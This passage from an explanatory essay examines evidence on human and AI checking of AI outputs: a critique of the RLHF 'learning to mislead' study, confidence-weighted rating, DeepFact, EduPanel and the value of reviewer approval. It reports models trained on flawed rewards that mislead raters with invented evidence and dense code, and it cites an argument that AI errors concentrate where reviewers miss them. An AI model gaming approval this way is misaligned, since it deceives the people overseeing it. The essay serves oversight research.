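The study's title attributes these results to RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code, reran part of the training, and found several problems.

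On the reading task, the reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The language model usually lacked the necessary information too, because the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged 86% to 88% of the shortened ones insufficient to determine the answer. A model can't learn to find missing information by reading more carefully, but it can learn to argue better for a guess. When the researchers repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

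The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged the model to write dense programs, which are harder for people to check.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. Using a setup close to the original, they first reproduced its pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, which required a newer language model that could take in longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. They found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

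To separate the effects of these changes, they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages mattered for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Changing the model and prompts was therefore enough to remove the original pattern, which conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The result also doesn't show that the model had stopped becoming more persuasive, because a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues had reported.

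Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or correct the other two experiments, partly because they had limited computing power. They report that the original researchers replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters also lack the time and information to check everything. This is a fair defense of using a weak reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. The original paper also mentioned neither restriction and described the training as standard.

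The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in systems trained on feedback from ordinary users. But they doubt that this study shows how strong the effect is when companies train models on the judgments of paid raters.

### Which findings about the raters survive

The errors affected the model's training, not how people judged its outputs. Raters who did not know which version they were grading still approved far more of the wrong outputs from the model after training than before it. The study therefore remains good evidence that people under these time limits can be misled by consistent arguments, invented evidence and programs that pass simple tests. Even before the training, raters approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers and 30% of the wrong programs.

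The experiment by Wen and colleagues is weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such outputs, or would raise false approvals by about 20 points. When they rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less, which supports the view that a flawed reward was to blame. This comparison shows the benefit of an accurate reward, but not how flawed the reward is in a typical company's training.

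### Giving confident verdicts more weight

If raters were surer of their correct verdicts than of their mistakes, engineers could make training more accurate by giving confident verdicts more weight. Suppose raters judge 100 wrong outputs and approve 40, and hesitant verdicts count half as much as confident ones. If the approvals are hesitant and the rejections confident, the weighted share of approvals falls from 40% to 25%. If the approvals are confident and the rejections hesitant, it rises to 57%.

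The value of weighting verdicts by raters' confidence depends on the relative accuracy of that confidence, meaning whether raters are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If all raters were equally overconfident, their overconfidence would do no harm, because every verdict would get the same weight. If a model made raters more certain of their false approvals, as seems to have happened on the reading task, weighting would be less useful and could be harmful.

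The closest test with human raters found little benefit. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used a set of comparisons in which 227 people chose the better of two answers and marked their preference as clear or slight. A reward model that used these marks scored 0.6 points higher on a separate benchmark than one that ignored them, a difference well within chance (p = .41). Using the level of agreement among four raters raised the score by 3.0 points. Raters' response times were not a useful guide.

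The strength of a preference isn't quite the same as confidence, since someone can be certain that one answer is slightly better. The raters also had only two options, so they couldn't express much. Agreement between raters looks more promising, but weighting by it would give extra weight to mistakes they share. They may all find the same false argument convincing, much as Panko's spreadsheet checkers tended to miss the same errors.

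Keeping only the most confident verdicts can work well when they come from a language model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labeled which of two answers was better, and a larger model learned from the labels. With one pair of models, the larger one scored 71.3% when it learned from only the most confident 30% of labels, 63.2% when it learned from all of them, and 61.8% when it learned from people's labels. These results don't show that people's confidence is informative enough to select their verdicts in the same way.

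An AI checker's confidence can help decide which outputs people should check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the system 87.7%. The researchers measured the system's confidence by how often it gave the same verdict when run repeatedly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the majority verdict of several raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the system. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when raters could also see the evidence the system had found.

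Showing raters the system's verdict with its reasoning or confidence helped less, because they then followed the verdict too often when it was wrong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. If engineers gave more weight to confident labels, they could end up favoring the ones that followed the model's suggestions most closely.

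None of these experiments weighted people's right-or-wrong verdicts by their stated confidence. A company could test this weighting by mixing in outputs it already knows to be correct or incorrect, without telling raters which ones they are. It could then see whether each rater is more confident when right, and estimate a and b directly. It would need to keep adding recent outputs from the model it is training, because raters who can spot the model's early mistakes may be confidently wrong about its later ones.

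## Specialists checking research reports written by AI

Some AI systems search the literature on a research question and write long reports, known as deep research reports. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a specialist may need hours to check a single difficult one. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists check these claims by hiding among them some whose correct verdict the researchers already knew.

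The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, and all had published in the area they checked. There were probably five of them, since each checked three of the 15 reports in the main test, but the paper doesn't give the number. Each specialist wrote six research questions, received six reports from three AI systems, and chose the report from each system that they felt most confident about checking. That choice may not have helped much, since the physics and music students could hardly tell which texts in their own field they had understood.

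The specialists checked about 40 claims from each report, mostly claims that were central to its argument or that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful. They searched for evidence and judged each claim supported, inconclusive or contradicted. They earned about $30 an hour and knew that full pay depended on passing a hidden test. The paper mentions no time limit, but the whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work, which suggests about 25 minutes per claim in the first round.

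Of the 621 claims, 143 were known-answer items, of which 23 were true and 120 were false. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports. One original sentence said that soil had about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the false version changed this to one per 300. Another false claim swapped the findings of two studies, and a third presented one of several influences on language learners' listening scores as the primary one.

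The specialists judged 87 of the 143 items correctly, or 60.8%.

### How bad is 60.8%?

Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84% on these items, because 84% of them were false. Choosing at random among the three verdicts would have given a score of about 61%, if the researchers counted both "inconclusive" and "contradicted" as correct for a false claim. They probably did, since they classify known-answer items only as supported or unsupported.

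However, the specialists were probably approving claims unless something looked wrong, rather than guessing. That habit was reasonable, since about 73% of the claims that the researchers had not falsified were supported, but it works badly on a test made up mostly of false claims.

The paper doesn't report the detection rate, which would be more informative than overall accuracy, but we can calculate its limits. If the specialists approved all 23 true items, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones (53%). If they rejected all the true ones, they caught 87 (73%). The actual rate is probably closer to 53%. A checker who caught 53% of false claims and approved every true one would be right about 87% of the time on the reports' other claims, so the overall accuracy of 60.8% doesn't mean that specialists misjudge four in ten of the claims they ordinarily read.

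The false items may have been harder to catch than the AI systems' own errors, because the researchers based them on mistakes seen in a pilot study and designed them to look plausible. In two of the three examples printed in the paper, the false version also lacks the original's link to a source, which would make it slower to check. The AI systems' own errors could take just as much work to check. One report stated that 75% of American participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injectable HIV drug to daily pills. To reject this, a specialist had to find that the trial was still running and that the cited press release never mentioned it.

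Mislabeled items don't explain the low score. About a month after the main study, the specialists saw the known-answer items, learned how the researchers had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. People more readily agree that a sentence is wrong after being shown the error, but the specialists would still have objected if many items had been mislabeled.

In the first round, Huang and colleagues asked specialists to mark themselves as certain, confident or uncertain. The paper reports that their confidence was high, but not how often they chose each option or how accurate they were when they did. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists missed many errors, but weak evidence that they were overconfident. It doesn't show whether they were more confident in their correct verdicts than in their mistaken ones.

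### Ruling on disputes

In the next round, an AI checker searched the literature and gave a verdict with reasons for each claim. When its verdict differed from a specialist's, the specialist decided which argument was stronger. Two more rounds used better AI checkers. Accuracy on the same 143 items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and then to 90.9%.

The table shows the first round of disputes, with the published percentages converted into numbers of items.

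| Specialist's first verdict | AI checker's verdict | Items | Correct after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Specialists ruled correctly in 51 of the 63 disputes (81%). If they had accepted every verdict from the AI checker, accuracy would have been 73%, so their judgment improved accuracy. Combining specialists with the checker worked well because their mistakes were largely unrelated. Given their error rates, both would have been wrong on about 15 items by chance, and both were wrong on 16. Panko's spreadsheet inspectors, by contrast, tended to miss the same errors.

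Amazon Science's article about the project, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, explains why ruling on a dispute may be easier than checking alone. Someone checking alone has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment, while someone ruling on a dispute can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

This is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The specialists saw the same claims again, the AI checkers improved from round to round, and the specialists could see from each disagreement where to look. No comparison group rechecked its verdicts without AI. A second look alone may explain some of the gain, but probably not all 30 points, since only three of Panko's 19 students corrected their faulty spreadsheets when they rechecked them.

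The benefit does not require a human judge either. When Huang and colleagues had AI systems rule on disputes with one another, the result was more accurate than the system under review was alone. Two separate searches for evidence seem to matter at least as much as who compares them.

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. If the specialist and the AI checker both accept a false claim, there is no dispute, so nobody looks at it again unless a later, better checker objects. After the final round, 13 of the 143 verdicts were still wrong.

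A specialist who rules on a dispute also depends on which evidence the AI checker presents. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not increase online workers' reliance on wrong advice, compared with no explanation. But it warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. Similarly, the model that Wen and colleagues trained supported wrong answers with real quotations. The AI checkers in *DeepFact* were not trained to persuade the specialists, who gave up a correct verdict in four of the 23 cases where the first AI checker was wrong.

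Specialists may also disagree about the standard rather than the facts. In Wilde, Fisher and colleagues' *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked claims from AI answers about the news. Their agreement was only .39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements were about strictness, such as how much evidence justifies writing that "most states" hold a view. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. For 60% of these claims, the reviewers found that the AI judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity. However, the experts were supposed to mark ambiguous claims true, so some of their verdicts in these cases were not mistakes.

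### Agreeing with a wrong score

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reported false alarms as well as the detection rate, but for scores given to teaching videos, not claims in reports. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points. Participants knew the AI judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

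Participants caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, if an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch. They also objected to 10% of the 80 scores the researchers considered correct. Larger errors were easier to catch. Participants caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They missed almost half of the four-point errors even though these move a score from one end of the scale to the other.

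Participants revised their own rating in 21% of cases when the AI score was a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues suggest that people often recognize a bad AI score without changing their own rating, but keeping it is usually the right response. Judging by the published rates, only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved toward a planted error.

What counts as an error is also less clear here than in *DeepFact*. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the participants' ratings and the AI judge's comments. The participants' first ratings agreed only moderately with one another (.38, on the same scale as in *NewsBench*). Someone who accepted a planted score for pacing may just have judged the pacing differently. The 44% and 10% are therefore better as an example of what a careful but fallible checker might achieve than as an estimate for people who review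 reports.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that 80% of the items in a document are correct and that a reviewer approves 90% of correct items and 56% of wrong ones, the rates in *EduPanel*. Out of 1,000 items, the reviewer approves 720 of the 800 correct ones and 112 of the 200 wrong ones. An approved item therefore has an 87% chance of being correct (720/832), up from 80% before review.

In general, let p be the share of items that are correct, and let a and b again be the rates of wrongful rejection and false approval. Then

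chance that an approved item is correct = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b].

The table applies the same reviewer, with a = .10 and b = .56, to documents of different quality.

| Items correct before checking | Correct if the reviewer approves | Correct if the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 19% |
| 80% | 87% | 48% |
| 95% | 97% | 81% |

Most of the confidence we can have in an approved item comes from the document's quality before anyone checked it. An objection from this reviewer is much more informative than an approval. In the middle row, an objection lowers the chance that an item is correct by 32 percentage points, while an approval raises it by less than 7. But almost half of the items the reviewer objects to in that row are correct, so someone has to recheck them before changing anything.

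Approval multiplies the odds that an item is correct by (1 − a)/b, which is about 1.6 for this reviewer. Someone who approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives a multiplier of 1, so their approval is no evidence that an item is correct. Raising the chance that an item is correct from 80% to 95% would take a multiplier of 4.75, which requires a detection rate of 81% at the same false alarm rate.

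The *DeepFact* results don't give a and b separately, but they do limit how much an approval could raise the chance that a claim was supported. About 73% of the claims that the researchers had not falsified were supported. If specialists were as good at catching the AI systems' errors as they were at catching planted ones, their unaided approval would have raised that chance to 85% at most. After three rounds of disputes, the same calculation gives at least 96%. Both figures assume that every wrong verdict on a false item was an approval.

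### Five errors in one report

A reviewer's signature usually covers a whole document. If a report contains five errors and the reviewer has a 44% chance of catching each one independently, the chance of catching all five is 0.44⁵, or 1.6%, and the chance of catching none is 0.56⁵, or 5.5%. On average, the reviewer catches 2.2 errors and misses 2.8.

Journal reviewers do no better. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which more than 400 reviewers examined each of three papers, which had nine major planted errors apiece. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 errors per paper, or about 30%. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

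The 1.6% figure depends on the errors being independent, so it could be too high or too low. Errors differ in difficulty. If the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of three errors and a 20% chance of catching each of the other two, the average is still 44%, but the chance of catching all five falls to 0.9%. If one of the five is a kind that the reviewer never notices, the chance is zero.

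Reviewers also have good and bad days. Suppose that one catches 80% of errors on half of the days and 8% on the other half. The average is again 44%, but the chance of catching all five rises to 16%, and the chance of catching none rises to 33%. The reviewer's signature doesn't show which reports had every error missed. The average of 2.2 errors caught per report is the same whether or not the catches are independent, so it is a safer figure to plan with.

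A second, independent reviewer with the same detection rate would raise the chance of catching all five errors to 15%. But reviewers often miss the same errors, as Panko's inspectors did. One of the *EduPanel* videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge caught the error, but all 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their first ratings. If each participant had independently had a 44% chance of noticing it, all 12 would have missed it about once in 1,000 times.

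In their pilot work, Huang and colleagues found that a second checker with slightly different expertise often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

AI reviewers also miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when an editor combines several lists of objections. Without the false alarm rate, no one can calculate how much these systems' approval should raise a reader's confidence in a paper.

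### What known-answer items can measure

Known-answer items let an editor measure a reviewer's accuracy without relying on the reviewer's own opinion of it. The editor hides some claims known to be false and some known to be true among the claims to check. The share of the false items that the reviewer flags estimates the detection rate, and the share of the true items flagged estimates the false alarm rate. The editor can then calculate how strongly an approval supports a claim, even if the reviewer always claims to be certain.

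The editor needs a fair number of both false and true items. Five specialists in *DeepFact* would have had about 24 false items each, which is enough to estimate one person's detection rate to within only about 20 percentage points. Estimating it to within ten points takes about 95 false items. Each specialist would also have had fewer than five true items, far too few to measure how often that person flags true items as false.

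Even with enough items, the results apply only to errors like the planted ones. In Litvak's experiment, the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. A specialist who judges one sentence at a time is unlikely to notice that a report leaves out a major study, and altered sentences don't test whether specialists catch such omissions.

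Planted errors may also differ from the ones an AI system makes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI systems that do safety research are trained on human approval, their remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some of these mistakes won't resemble human ones. If so, reviewers would be better at catching planted errors than the errors AI systems make. Systems that share training data may also make the same mistakes, so an AI checker could accept a false claim made by the system that wrote the report. The nearly independent mistakes in *DeepFact* came from items that people had altered, and may not be typical of errors that an AI system makes on its own.

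The *DeepFact* specialists knew that hidden test items would affect their pay, so they may have been more careful than a reviewer with nothing at stake. To measure how well ordinary checking works, an editor would have to hide such items in ordinary work and remove the false ones before publication.
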